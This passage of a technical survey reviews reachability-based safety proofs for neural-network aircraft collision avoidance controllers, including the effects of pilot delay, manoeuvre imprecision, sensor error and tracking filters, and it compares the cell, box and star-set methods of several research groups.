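If the ownship is faster, it can pull away from such a pursuer by up to 15 ft per second, which appears to be enough for the proof. At equal speeds it has no such advantage, and an intruder that starts out alongside may edge closer from cell to cell until it reaches the NMAC region. Julian and Kochenderfer say more generally that the method cannot guarantee safety when the intruder has at least as much control authority as the ownship. If the intruder really does give chase, the proof should fail, since the intruder may well be able to force a collision. If it flies straight, the failure may not be evidence of a flaw in the networks. Smaller cells would reduce the effect, but halving them in all three dimensions would raise the number of queries from 14.8 billion to about 118 billion.

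## Sensor error, pilot delay and imprecise turns

Julian and Kochenderfer also relaxed the baseline assumptions of a prompt, precise pilot and perfect sensors, one at a time. In the cell method, uncertainty about how the aircraft move expands the reachable set by enlarging $R_{c,a}$, the region that they can reach from cell $c$ in one second under advisory $a$. Uncertainty about sensor readings expands it by enlarging $A_c$, the set of advisories that the network may issue in the cell.

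### Imprecise manoeuvres

Julian and Kochenderfer model an imprecise pilot by adding a margin $\delta$ to the pilot's range of accelerations. In VerticalCAS, a pilot who receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min accelerates upwards at between $12.2-\delta$ and $12.2+\delta$ ft/s², and may choose a different rate every second. For the strengthened advisories, the range is centred on 13.4 ft/s². Under COC, the pilot may accelerate at up to $3+\delta$ ft/s² in either direction.

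The earlier single-step example, in which the ownship descends away from an intruder 500 to 510 ft above it, shows how quickly this increases the number of cells. With $\delta = 0$, the region touches four cells. With $\delta = 5$, the ownship's vertical rate a second later is between $-27.2$ and $-15.2$ ft/s, a range six times as wide, and the region touches 14 cells. Each of these spreads again in the next second.

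The VerticalCAS proof nevertheless survives a good deal of imprecision:

| $\delta$ (ft/s²) | Acceleration in an ordinary climb (ft/s²) | Proved separation at $\tau = 0$ | Proved separation in the steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 390 ft | 530 ft |
| 1 | 11.2 to 13.2 | 375 ft | 530 ft |
| 2 | 10.2 to 14.2 | 215 ft | 510 ft |
| 3 | 9.2 to 15.2 | 200 ft | 510 ft |
| 4 | 8.2 to 16.2 | 113 ft | 420 ft |
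| 5 | 7.2 to 17.2 | 101 ft | 420 ft |
| 6 | 6.2 to 18.2 | 12 ft (no proof) | none |

The aircraft need 100 ft of separation, so at $\delta = 5$ the proof has a margin of one foot. The proof's failure at $\delta = 6$ may come from over-approximation, so the true limit could be higher.

Julian and Kochenderfer computed the VerticalCAS score table assuming accelerations of about 8.3 to 16.2 ft/s² for ordinary climbs and descents. The proof at $\delta = 4$ covers this whole range. None of the proofs covers their assumption that the pilot may accelerate at up to 10.7 ft/s² in either direction under COC. The proofs also don't cover their assumption that the intruder may accelerate at up to $g/8$, because in the proofs the intruder flies level. A score table can allow for such a wide range of behaviour because it weights each response by its probability, whereas in a reachability proof a very unlikely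 response counts as much as a typical one.

HorizontalCAS is far more fragile. Here $\delta$ is a margin on the turn rates of both aircraft, so the intruder may also turn slightly. Although the baseline proof left a fair safety margin, a slight increase in $\delta$ makes the reachable set include an NMAC.

Rounding is probably part of the reason, as with the equal speeds. If both aircraft fly exactly straight, a relative heading between 10 and 11 degrees stays in its one-degree cell. If each may turn at up to 0.2 degrees per second, the relative heading a second later is between 9.6 and 11.4 degrees, which the analysis rounds out to whole cells, from 9 to 12 degrees. A margin of 0.01 degrees per second would have the same effect.

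Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerting. These networks alert in a larger region, and so more often, and the method proved them safe at $\delta = 0.2$ degrees per second. Even at that rate, an aircraft flying at 200 ft/s drifts about 1,250 ft to one side in a minute. The table's designers assumed much greater imprecision, with turns of up to 1.5 degrees per second for an aircraft under COC and up to 1 degree per second for the intruder.

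The paper's list of turn-rate limits gives strong right turns a positive sign and strong left turns a negative one. This contradicts the paper's definitions of the advisories and the signs it gives weak turns. It is probably a mistake in the list, since a controller that turned the wrong way on every strong advisory would be unlikely to pass the reachability analysis.

### Pilot delay

To model a pilot delay of three seconds, the analysis stores the last three advisories with each cell and lets the ownship follow any of them in the next second. With nine advisories, a VerticalCAS cell has up to 729 such histories. This covers both a pilot who is always three seconds late and one whose delay changes from second to second.

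With this delay and $\delta = 0$, many NMAC states became reachable in VerticalCAS. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the network advises a descent. The pilot is still following an older advisory to climb, and climbs past the intruder. The intruder is now below, so the network may advise a climb just as the pilot begins to follow the advisory to descend. If this continues, the ownship stays close to the intruder's altitude until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

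Julian and Kochenderfer fixed this with a rule outside the network. The system may reverse its advice once, and if the network's output would reverse it a second time, the system repeats the previous advisory. The only change to the analysis is that it must also store the number of reversals. With this rule, the reachable set at $\tau = 0$ contains no NMAC. The rule helps because, three seconds after the last permitted reversal, every advisory that the pilot might still be following points the same way.

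The proof therefore applies to the network and the rule together. This is reasonable, because the real system also adjusts its scores in flight. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such "online costs" in ACAS X, including some that suppress descend advisories near the ground. The assumption that the intruder flies level is a more serious limitation. If the intruder could change altitude, a second reversal might be the only way to avoid a collision, and the rule would forbid that reversal.

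Three seconds is also a fairly short delay. TCAS, the system airliners carry today, assumes five seconds when it projects the effect of an advisory. ACAS X's designers instead assign a probability to each length of delay when they optimise the table.

### Sensor error

For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer modelled an error of up to 5 per cent in the intruder's position. Before using the verifier to find which advisories are possible in a cell, they extended the cell in $x$ and $y$ by 5 per cent of the distance to its centre. They still computed the motion from the original cell, because a sensor error affects the advisory but not the aircraft's actual positions. At 10,000 ft the extension is 500 ft in each direction, equal to the radius of the NMAC circle. At 3,800 ft, about the last point at which a strong turn avoids a head-on intruder, it is 190 ft.

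The verifier ReluVal took about a hundred times as long on the enlarged cells. The baseline took 227 CPU-hours, so this implies over 20,000 CPU-hours.

The proof failed because, in many of the enlarged cells, the networks could advise either strong left or strong right, regardless of the previous advisory. The ownship could then receive alternating advisories until an NMAC occurred.

The dependence on the previous advisory is supposed to prevent this. After a strong left advisory, the network should keep advising left until the intruder is some way past the point where the network would otherwise switch, and likewise after a strong right. This creates a band of positions in which the system continues the turn it began. If the sensor error is wider than the band, the measured position can jump from one side to the other, and each jump can cause a reversal. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest a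 heavier penalty on reversals or the rule that fixed the pilot delay problem, but they give no results for either in this case.

The assumed error is harsh in that it can change completely from one second to the next, so an intruder at 10,000 ft may seem to jump 1,000 ft sideways and back. However, it affects only the position, which is lenient because the networks still receive the intruder's exact heading. Sheikhi and Bak later included sensor noise and delay among the variants of their closed-loop benchmark.

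### Bounding the probability of a collision

As the assumptions about the pilot and the intruder become more realistic, a worst-case proof eventually fails, because some sequence of bad responses will lead to a collision. If a pilot has a 20 per cent chance of accelerating the wrong way in each second, independently of the others, the probability of doing so for ten seconds in a row is about one in ten million. A reachable set includes this case regardless of how unlikely it is. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) therefore computed an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*.

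Their method starts with the same cells and the same sets $A_c$ of possible advisories. Each advisory now has a finite number of outcomes, where outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and leads from cell $c$ to somewhere in a set of cells $C_i(c,a)$. NMAC cells get the value 1, and for every other cell

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \; \sum_i \, p_i \max_{c' \in C_i(c,a)} P(c').$$

For example, suppose a climb is the only possible advisory in a cell and has three outcomes, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst cells that these outcomes can reach have values of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.10, the cell's value is $0.005 + 0.0015 + 0.02 = 0.0265$. If the network might also advise a descent there, with a value of 0.04, the cell's value rises to 0.04. The method averages only over the behaviour of the pilot and the intruder. It still assumes the worst about where in the cell the aircraft are and which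 advisory the network issues, so $P(c)$ is never too low.

Katz, Julian and colleagues applied this to nine VerticalCAS networks, each with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Unlike the networks in the 2019 proofs, these take the intruder's vertical rate as an input. The pilot responds to each advisory a second late, and not always correctly. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min, the ownship accelerates upwards at $g/3$ with probability 0.5, upwards at $g/2$ with probability 0.3, and downwards at $g/3$ with probability 0.2. The intruder accelerates up or down at $g/8$ or holds its vertical rate, each with probability one third.

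With large cells the bound is useless, because taking the worst cell at every step soon pushes every value towards 1. The method therefore splits a cell whenever the cells it might lead to have very different values. In a trial with the intruder's descent rate fixed at 90 ft/s, the highest bound 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation was 1.0 with 340,000 cells, 0.372 with 2.3 million and 0.0305 with 8.9 million. Further splits where the choice of advisory mattered lowered it to 0.0268, with 12 million cells. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest of these cells would have needed 236 million cells.

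The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores. When both aircraft are level 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of an NMAC is below 0.0473. Over all starting states, it is below 0.0605. In the worst case, the intruder is about 660 ft below the ownship and descending at about 78 ft/s, while the ownship descends towards it at nearly 100 ft/s.

Most of the 5 or 6 per cent NMAC probability seems to come from the pilot model. With the same pilot model, the original score table has NMAC probabilities only slightly lower than the bounds for the networks, and simulations of the networks gave similar results. The 5 or 6 per cent is also a maximum over starting states, so it is not comparable with the probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ that Julian and colleagues found for the original networks, which is an average over simulated encounters.

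The guarantee is weaker than the 2019 proofs in that the calculation ends at $\tau = 0$ and does not count any later NMAC. The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the pilot model, which are assumed rather than measured. The pilot and the intruder are now unpredictable, but the networks still receive the exact state of the encounter.

### The tracking filter

A real aircraft has to infer the intruder's position and motion. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, transponder replies provide the range, calculated from the time a reply takes to arrive, and an altitude rounded to fixed steps. The bearing comes from differences in the signal's amplitude and phase, and its errors tend to persist from one reading to the next. A *tracking filter*, such as a Kalman filter, combines successive readings into an estimate of the intruder's position and velocity and a measure of the estimate's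 uncertainty.

ACAS X does not then look up a single state in its table. The tracker supplies a *belief state*, a set of possible states $s_i$ with weights $w_i$, and the system chooses the advisory with the best average score. With low scores better, as in the original networks, this is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_i w_i\, Q(s_i, a).$$

TCAS, by contrast, uses only a single best estimate.

The averaging matters for verification because it can select an advisory that is not the best one in any possible state. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly left or slightly right of the nose. In the first case a right turn scores 0, a left turn 10 and COC 4, and in the second case the scores for the turns are swapped. A turn has the lowest score in each case, but COC has the lowest average, 4 compared with 5 for either turn, so the system advises COC. The sensor-error analysis of HorizontalCAS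 would miss this, because $A_c$ contains only advisories that are best at some point in the enlarged cell. The analysis is therefore not conservative for a system that averages over a belief, even though it allows large errors.

The filter also has memory, so its internal state becomes part of the closed loop's state. A filter that estimates three quantities stores three estimates and a covariance matrix with six distinct entries, which describes the size of the estimation errors and how they are related. Dividing the range of each of these nine numbers into ten intervals would multiply the 74.1 million cells of HorizontalCAS by a billion.

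### Work on estimation error since 2022

Several later studies of collision avoidance include imperfect perception, but most of them rely on simulation. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) studied an aircraft that detects intruders with a camera and avoids them with a vertical controller loosely based on ACAS X. They computed how much each missed detection raises the risk of a collision. A miss adds the most risk when there is barely enough time left to avoid the intruder, and almost none when a collision is already inevitable. Training the detector to avoid the riskiest misses reduced NMACs by 37 per cent in 1,000 simulated encounters. Corso and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety or cover perception systems that use filtering.

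In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) used simulations to find how good a detector has to be to keep the probability of an NMAC below a limit. They varied the detector's field of view and how its detection probability falls with distance, and accepted a combination when the simulations gave 95 per cent confidence that it met the limit. Their example uses a limit of 0.3, which demonstrates the method but would not serve as an aviation requirement.

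*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports flight tests of a system that avoids other aircraft using only cameras, at closing speeds of up to 144 km/h. This is about 131 ft/s, a third of the closing speed in the head-on HorizontalCAS encounter.

In *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) model a controller that observes the world through a neural network. The network sorts the continuous state of the world into a finite number of categories. The controller receives only the category and maintains a probability distribution over the rest. Their algorithm computes upper and lower bounds on the best achievable expected reward, and one of their two case studies is aircraft collision avoidance. The algorithm produces a new controller rather than checking an existing one.

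*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) comes closest to the missing analysis. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which a controller can stay safe against the worst possible disturbance. The method adds the filter's estimate and covariance to the state, and treats each surprising measurement as a move by an adversary, limited according to the current covariance. The unsafe region also grows and shrinks with the covariance, so the controller keeps a larger distance when the estimate is poor. One example uses an extended Kalman filter in Air3D, a standard pursuit problem between two vehicles moving in two dimensions. In simulations across the paper's examples, the method nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the controller treated the estimate as the true state.

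The guarantee is that the system is safe at any given instant with at least a chosen probability, which is much weaker than a guarantee for a whole encounter. If the probability is 99 per cent at each of 60 instants, the probability of being safe at all 60 may be as low as 40 per cent. Paudel and Borquez also compute the best available manoeuvre, whereas a proof about ACAS Xu would have to use whatever advisory the networks issue.

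The main closed-loop studies of the original networks up to 2022 leave out these uncertainties. Katz, Julian and colleagues point out that neither Clavière and colleagues nor Manzanas Lopez and colleagues allow for any uncertainty in the aircraft's motion. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, an immediate and exact response to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions seriously limit a proof of safety. They matter less for a counterexample, because a model that allows errors and delays up to some limit includes the case with none, so a collision under ideal conditions is still possible in it.

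## Forward reachability on the original networks (2020–2021)

The 2019 proofs covered stand-in networks whose inputs Julian and Kochenderfer had chosen to suit their analysis. Two groups then analyzed the original ACAS Xu networks. Arthur Clavière worked with colleagues at Collins Aerospace, ISAE-SUPAERO and ONERA in France, and Diego Manzanas Lopez with colleagues at Vanderbilt University, two other American universities and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Both groups worked forward from chosen starting states and followed only the states that could arise from them, whereas the cell method begins by finding the possible advisories in every cell of the state space.

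Both groups also simplified the encounter in the same way. The aircraft are at the same altitude, so $\tau$ is zero and only five of the 45 networks are used. The intruder flies straight, and each analysis fixes the speeds of both aircraft.

### Boxes paired with advisories

Clavière and colleagues build their reachable sets from *symbolic states*. A symbolic state is a pair $(B, a)$, where $B$ is a box that gives a range for each continuous variable, and $a$ is the one advisory that the ownship is following. The variables are the intruder's position relative to the ownship, its relative heading $\psi$ and the two speeds. If $x$ points along the ownship's nose and $y$ to its left, the relative motion is

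$$\dot x = v_{\text{int}}\cos\psi - v_{\text{own}} + u\,y, \qquad \dot y = v_{\text{int}}\sin\psi - u\,x, \qquad \dot\psi = -u,$$

where $u$ is the turn rate that $a$ prescribes.

In this model each advisory takes effect one second late. For each pair $(B, a)$, the analysis therefore moves $B$ forward one second under the *old* advisory $a$, which gives a new box $B'$. It also runs the network for previous advisory $a$ on the positions in $B$ to find every advisory $a'$ the network might issue. The pairs $(B', a')$ are the starting point for the next second.

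The tool DynIBEX computes the motion by *validated simulation*, which encloses all solutions of a differential equation rather than approximating one of them. Suppose the intruder is between 7,920 and 8,000 ft ahead and closing head-on at 1,300 ft/s. For the next tenth of a second, the tool starts with a candidate box, such as 7,780 to 8,010 ft. Moving at 1,300 ft/s for up to a tenth of a second keeps the intruder between 7,790 and 8,000 ft, which is inside the box, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that no trajectory leaves the box during that interval. The tool then computes a tighter box for the end of the interval, here 7,790 to 7,870 ft, using an ordinary numerical integration formula plus a bound on its error.

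The box for the whole interval shows whether an NMAC is possible at any moment in it, and the analysis continues from the tighter box. Clavière and colleagues use ten such intervals per second. With only one interval per second, an intruder crossing diagonally at 900 ft/s would need a box more than 600 ft on each side, most of which it would never enter.

The analysis converts the box into ranges of distance and bearing for the networks' inputs, and ReluVal computes a range for each of the five scores. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so an advisory is possible unless the bottom of its range is above the top of another's. For example, suppose strong left scores between 8 and 11, COC between 10 and 14, and the others above 12. Only strong left and COC are possible, because the others always score higher than strong left. The analysis must then follow both advisories,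 each with the whole box $B'$, even if strong left is possible only in one corner.

### Merging boxes to limit the branching

With up to five advisories per box, the number of pairs could grow fivefold every second. Clavière and colleagues limited each starting box to five pairs. When there are more, the algorithm finds the two boxes with the same advisory whose centres are closest, replaces them with the smallest box that contains both, and repeats this until five pairs remain. It never merges boxes with different advisories, because the advisory determines which network runs next. A limit below five therefore could not work.

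The limit makes the computing time proportional to the length of the encounter instead of exponential in it, but it increases over-approximation. If an ownship may have started its left turn at either of two times, the merged box also contains all the positions in between, which no aircraft reaches. The paper defines the distance between centres by adding squared feet to squared radians, so a difference of half a radian in heading counts for less than one foot of position, although it changes an encounter far more.

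Another weakness of boxes is that they widen as the frame of reference turns with the ownship. When a square rotates by 3 degrees, the square needed to enclose it, with sides along the axes, is about 5 per cent wider, and ten seconds of strong turning compound this to more than 60 per cent. However, the boxes need not line up with a fixed grid, so the analysis avoids the rounding to whole cells that made the cell method fail at equal speeds.

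### What twelve days of computing proved

In the encounter that Clavière and colleagues analysed, the ownship flies at 700 ft/s and the intruder at 600 ft/s. The ownship detects the intruder when it is 8,000 ft away. The intruder can be anywhere on the circle of that radius around the ownship, with any heading that points into the circle. The initial advisory is COC. The encounter ends when the intruder leaves the circle, and the analysis runs for at most 20 seconds.

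A single box around all these starting positions would contain the ownship itself, and therefore an NMAC. Clavière and colleagues cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which makes 198,764 starting boxes. Where the analysis failed, they halved the box in $x$, $y$ and $\psi$ and tried again with the eight pieces. They did this at most twice, so each original box could end up as 64. If $n_d$ is the number of boxes that the analysis proved safe after $d$ rounds of splitting, the share of starting states with a proof is

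$$c = \frac{100}{198{,}764}\left(n_0 + \frac{n_1}{8} + \frac{n_2}{64}\right) \text{ per cent}.$$

The analysis took about 12 days on two 12-core processors and proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. The share was about 75 per cent where the intruder came from the front left or front right, and between 85 and 100 per cent elsewhere. Those two regions also took the most time, about 50,000 seconds for each 500 ft of arc, compared with 1,000 seconds or less for most of the rest.

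These were the first sound closed-loop guarantees for the original networks. The other 9.7 per cent of starting states were not proved safe, but many of these failures may come from over-approximation rather than unsafe behaviour. Clavière and colleagues suggest that the front left and front right are potential weaknesses of the controller, but the evidence does not show whether the weakness is in the controller or in the analysis.

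The time limit may explain some failures. The algorithm reports a proof only if it can also show that the intruder leaves the circle within 20 seconds. If neither aircraft turns, an intruder approaching from 52 degrees to the left with a relative speed of 656 ft/s takes about 24 seconds to cross the circle. The algorithm would report no proof even if that intruder passed 1,000 ft from the ownship. A head-on intruder would cross in 12 seconds.

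A few of the starting states lead to an NMAC whatever the networks advise. In an exact head-on encounter, the aircraft close at 1,300 ft/s, and because of the one-second delay the ownship cannot begin to turn until they are 6,700 ft apart. It then turns at 3 degrees per second on a circle with a radius of about 13,370 ft. In the remaining 5.1 seconds, it moves only about 480 ft sideways, and the closest distance is about 485 ft. Without the delay, the closest distance would be about 690 ft. An NMAC is unavoidable only within about 15 ft of an exact head-on collision course, so these encounters make up a tiny part of the 9.7 per cent. But they mean that a proof for every starting state was never possible. The cause is the 8,000 ft detection range combined with the delay, not an error in the networks, which accept distances up to 60,760 ft.

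Even a system that never gave any advice would avoid an NMAC from about 97 per cent of the starting states, which is the baseline for the figure of 90.3 per cent. If neither aircraft turns, an NMAC happens only when the relative velocity points to within $\arcsin(500/8000) \approx 3.6$ degrees of the ownship, which is true of about 3 per cent of starting positions and headings. An intruder behind the ownship, for instance, is 100 ft/s slower and cannot catch up.

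Proving that a harmless encounter stays safe still has some value, because it shows that the networks do not turn the ownship into the intruder's path. But there are about three times as many states without a proof as states in which the ownship needs to act. The paper's overall percentage therefore does not show how many dangerous encounters the networks resolve.

Clavière and colleagues propose that an onboard monitor use a partial proof to check whether an encounter begins in a proved state, and hand over to a more robust controller if it does not. They also suggest retraining the networks with more data from the regions where the proof failed.

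### The objection to checking once a second

Clavière and colleagues criticise the cell method because it computes the reachable states only at discrete instants, which they say makes it "not totally sound". The criticism is correct in general, but the proved separations in HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are large enough to test whether it matters there.

The HorizontalCAS proof guarantees 1,046 ft at each one-second step. With speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s, the distance between the aircraft cannot change faster than 385 ft/s. Every moment is within half a second of a step, so the distance at any time is at least

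$$1046 - \tfrac12 \times 385 \approx 850 \text{ ft}.$$

This is well above 500 ft, so the horizontal result still holds. The bound applies however the aircraft move. Because their paths are nearly straight over one second, the true minimum is higher, at about 1,025 ft.

For the same argument to work at these speeds, a proof must show a separation of about 700 ft at the steps. Julian and Kochenderfer proved the retrained HorizontalCAS networks safe for turn-rate errors of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but they do not give a separation, so the objection may still apply to that result.

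In VerticalCAS, the intruder flies level and only the ownship accelerates vertically. If its acceleration never exceeds $A$, the altitude gap between two steps can fall at most $A/8$ below the smaller of its values at those steps. With a margin of $\delta = 5$ ft/s² on the pilot's acceleration, $A$ is at most 18.4 ft/s², so the gap can dip by up to 2.3 ft. Julian and Kochenderfer proved a separation of 101 ft for this margin, which could become 98.7 ft, just below the NMAC limit of 100 ft. At $\delta = 4$, the proved separation at $\tau = 0$ is 113 ft, which stays above the limit even after the dip. The objection therefore rules out at most the $\delta = 5$ result, the last and tightest of the vertical results.

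Clavière and colleagues also object that the cell method examines states that no encounter can reach. This adds computation but does not make the method unsound. The extra computation lets the cell method cover unlimited time and any intruder that appears at the edge of the sensing range, whereas the forward analysis covers 20 seconds from one set of starting states.

### Ten encounter scenarios

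Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed ten closed-loop tests to complement the ten open-loop properties of Katz and colleagues. Each test is an encounter with fixed speeds and a small region of starting positions. They sampled intruder speeds and bearings, and calculated the ownship's speed and the intruder's heading so that the aircraft would collide if neither turned.

In the "left abeam" scenario, for example, the intruder starts 43,736 ft directly to the left and flies at 1,050 ft/s, on a heading 24.6 degrees to the right of the ownship's. Its forward speed of 954.6 ft/s equals the ownship's, and its sideways speed of 437 ft/s brings it to the ownship after 100 seconds. The starting distance is the radius of a weak turn at 1,145 ft/s, the highest speed considered.

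The last column of the table follows from the speeds and positions that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list.

| Scenario | Intruder's starting position | Distance (ft) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | If neither aircraft turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | 90° left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 | collision after 100 s |
| Intruder tail chase | behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 | collision after 100 s |
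| Right gaining | 135° right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 | miss by about 4,500 ft |
| Left gaining | 135° left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 | collision after 100 s |
| Left closing | 45° left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 | collision after 437 s |
| Right abeam | 90° right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 | collision after 100 s |
| Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 | collision after 100 s |
| Right closing | 45° right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 | collision after 100 s |
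| Ownship tail chase | ahead | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 | collision after 100 s |
| Head-on | ahead | 120,000 | 600 | 600 | collision after 100 s |

The listed values do not put the aircraft on a collision course in the "right gaining" scenario. An ownship speed of about 116 ft/s would, but the table gives 100 ft/s. The scenario therefore tests little beyond whether the networks create a danger where there was none.

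In nine of the ten scenarios, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues justify this with American flight rules, which assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound traffic and so generally keep aircraft flying in opposite directions at least 1,000 ft apart vertically. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but a collision avoidance system is meant for cases where normal separation has failed.

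The controller in these tests runs every two seconds instead of every second. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose this period as a compromise, since very frequent changes of direction could make the aircraft switch back and forth between turns and infrequent ones could lead to crashes. Their closed loop therefore differs from the one that Clavière and colleagues analysed, even though the networks are the same. A proof for one period does not carry over to the other, because the networks run at different points and may issue different advisories.

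### Star sets

Instead of boxes, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used *star sets*. A star set consists of a centre $c$, some vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and linear constraints on the coefficients $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$:

$$\Theta = \Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i v_i \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\Big\}.$$

For an ownship whose starting position is uncertain by ±5,000 ft in $x$ and ±200 ft in $y$, the vectors are $(5000, 0)$ and $(0, 200)$, and the constraints keep both coefficients between $-1$ and $1$.

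Applying an affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ to a star set is exact. The centre becomes $Wc + b$, each vector becomes $Wv_i$, and the constraints don't change. If the map rotates the uncertain region by 45 degrees, the result is still a thin rectangle with an area of 4 million square feet. The smallest axis-aligned box containing it would have an area of 54 million square feet.

Each layer of a ReLU network is an affine map followed by the ReLU. Over a star set, the input to a neuron is a linear expression in the coefficients. If this input can be both positive and negative, a single extra constraint splits the set in two. The neuron's output equals its input in one piece and is zero in the other, so both pieces are again star sets. After the last layer, the five scores in each piece are linear expressions in the coefficients. Requiring strong left to have the lowest score then adds four more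 linear constraints.

The same coefficients describe the positions that went into the network, so the four constraints also pick out the part of the input region where the network advises strong left. A box analysis with ranges for the scores shows only that strong left is possible somewhere in the box.

Most of the remaining error comes from converting positions into distance and bearing, which is not an affine map. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used two tools that handle this conversion differently. *NNV* treats the distance and the two angles as extra state variables with their own differential equations, making nine variables in total, and uses another tool, CORA, to over-approximate their motion. *nnenum* simulates trajectories within each set and fits a local linear approximation to the results. This is much faster, but unlike validated simulation, it does not enclose the approximation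 error.

### Why splitting on advisories keeps the sets small

In the ownship tail chase, the ownship approaches a slow intruder from behind, starting up to 5,000 ft to either side of the intruder's track. The networks turn the ownship left if it starts more than about 2,000 ft to the left of the track, and right otherwise, according to *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (2023), the later version of the study by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues.

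The analysis splits the 10,000 ft wide region at the boundary between advisories, which gives one set about 3,000 ft wide and another about 7,000 ft wide. Further splits divide the same 10,000 ft into narrower pieces, so a later boundary passes through only a few of them. Smaller pieces also make the local linear approximation more accurate. If the analysis instead applied both advisories to the entire region, it would have two sets, each 10,000 ft wide. Both would probably straddle the next boundary as well, and the number of sets would double again.

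With NNV, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues do not always cut the sets so exactly, but they record which advisory belongs to which set. In their example, each set allows two advisories at every step. After ten steps, the record leaves 512 sets, compared with 781,250 if the tool had to combine every set with every advisory that occurs anywhere. The number of sets still grows exponentially, but the base is the number of advisories possible for each set, usually one or two.

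### Why the intruder tail chase exhausted NNV's memory

In the 2021 study, the uncertainty in the ownship's position was ±100 ft in both directions for NNV and ±5,000 by ±200 ft for nnenum, an area 100 times as large. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also made the NNV analysis easier by simulating the first part of each encounter, while the advisory was still COC, and adding the uncertainty only afterwards.

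NNV nevertheless ran out of memory in the scenario where the intruder chases the ownship from behind. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the sets split "infinitely many times" when both coordinates were uncertain, and they attribute this to the form of the differential equations and the over-approximation. A possible explanation is that the intruder's bearing jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ directly behind the ownship, so any uncertainty about the ownship's position forces the analysis to split the set there. If the next over-approximation enlarges each half a little, both halves cross the jump again and must be split again, and this repeats without end.

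NNV finished that scenario when the starting region had no uncertainty in $y$ and only ±100 ft in $x$. The failure therefore came from the analysis and was not evidence of a collision. In the 2023 version, NNV first partitions the starting region, and it completed all ten scenarios, including this one, with the full uncertainty of ±5,000 by ±200 ft.

### The results, and how far they reach

In 2021, both tools reported that the ownship avoids an NMAC in all ten scenarios. They reported the same in 2023, when the regions for NNV were larger. The networks turn the ownship away from the side the intruder comes from. In the head-on encounter, they turn it weakly to the right.

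These encounters are much easier than those of Clavière and colleagues because the ownship acts early. In the head-on scenario, it first turns when the aircraft are about 60,000 ft apart, 50 seconds before they would meet. A single two-second weak turn changes its heading by 3 degrees, which takes it about 1,500 ft off its original line in the remaining 48 seconds. An ownship that detects a head-on intruder at 8,000 ft has about six seconds before they would meet.

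For this reason, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues make an unfair comparison in the 2023 version. They contrast the 75 per cent that Clavière and colleagues proved for intruders from the front left and right with their own complete proofs in the seven scenarios where the intruder comes from the side. Star sets probably helped, since they are more precise than boxes. But the 75 per cent is for all headings at a range of 8,000 ft with a delayed controller, while the complete proofs are for seven selected regions, each with one intruder heading and a starting distance of more than 38,000 ft.

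The starting regions also vary in difficulty. In the left abeam scenario, the relative motion is entirely along $x$, so moving the ownship 5,000 ft in $x$ only changes the time of the collision. Every starting position leads to an NMAC if neither aircraft turns. In the head-on scenario, the same 5,000 ft takes the ownship out of the intruder's path, and only the middle tenth of the region, within 500 ft of the intruder's line, would lead to an NMAC.

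The objection to discrete instants applies to nnenum more than to the cell method, because nnenum computes the sets only once every two seconds. Aircraft closing head-on at 1,200 ft/s cover 2,400 ft between two checks and can pass through the NMAC circle in that time. The argument used above for HorizontalCAS would exclude this only if the separation at the checks were at least 1,700 ft. The early turns make such a separation plausible, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that the ownship always stays much further away than the NMAC limit, but they do not give a minimum distance. NNV can compute the sets for the whole of each interval, so its proofs are less open to this objection.

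NNV is also much slower, averaging 140,819 seconds (39 hours) per scenario compared with 172 seconds for nnenum. That is a factor of about 800, although the paper's conclusion says "about 4 orders of magnitude". The paper also compares both tools with random simulation. One could run about 520,000 simulations in the time nnenum takes, or 0.13 per square foot of the starting region, and 114 per square foot in the time NNV takes. Even at that density, simulations would not cover the points in between, but 39 hours is a long time to spend on a region of 10,000 by 400 ft at a single pair of speeds.

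The aircraft's trajectories also differed between the two tools. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario with both implementations. The trajectories agreed to within a tiny fraction of a foot in seven scenarios and to within a foot in the left abeam scenario. The ownship's $x$ position differed by up to 271 ft in the head-on scenario and by up to about 1,100 ft in the intruder tail chase. At one step of the head-on scenario, nnenum produced only COC, while NNV also produced some weak right turns.

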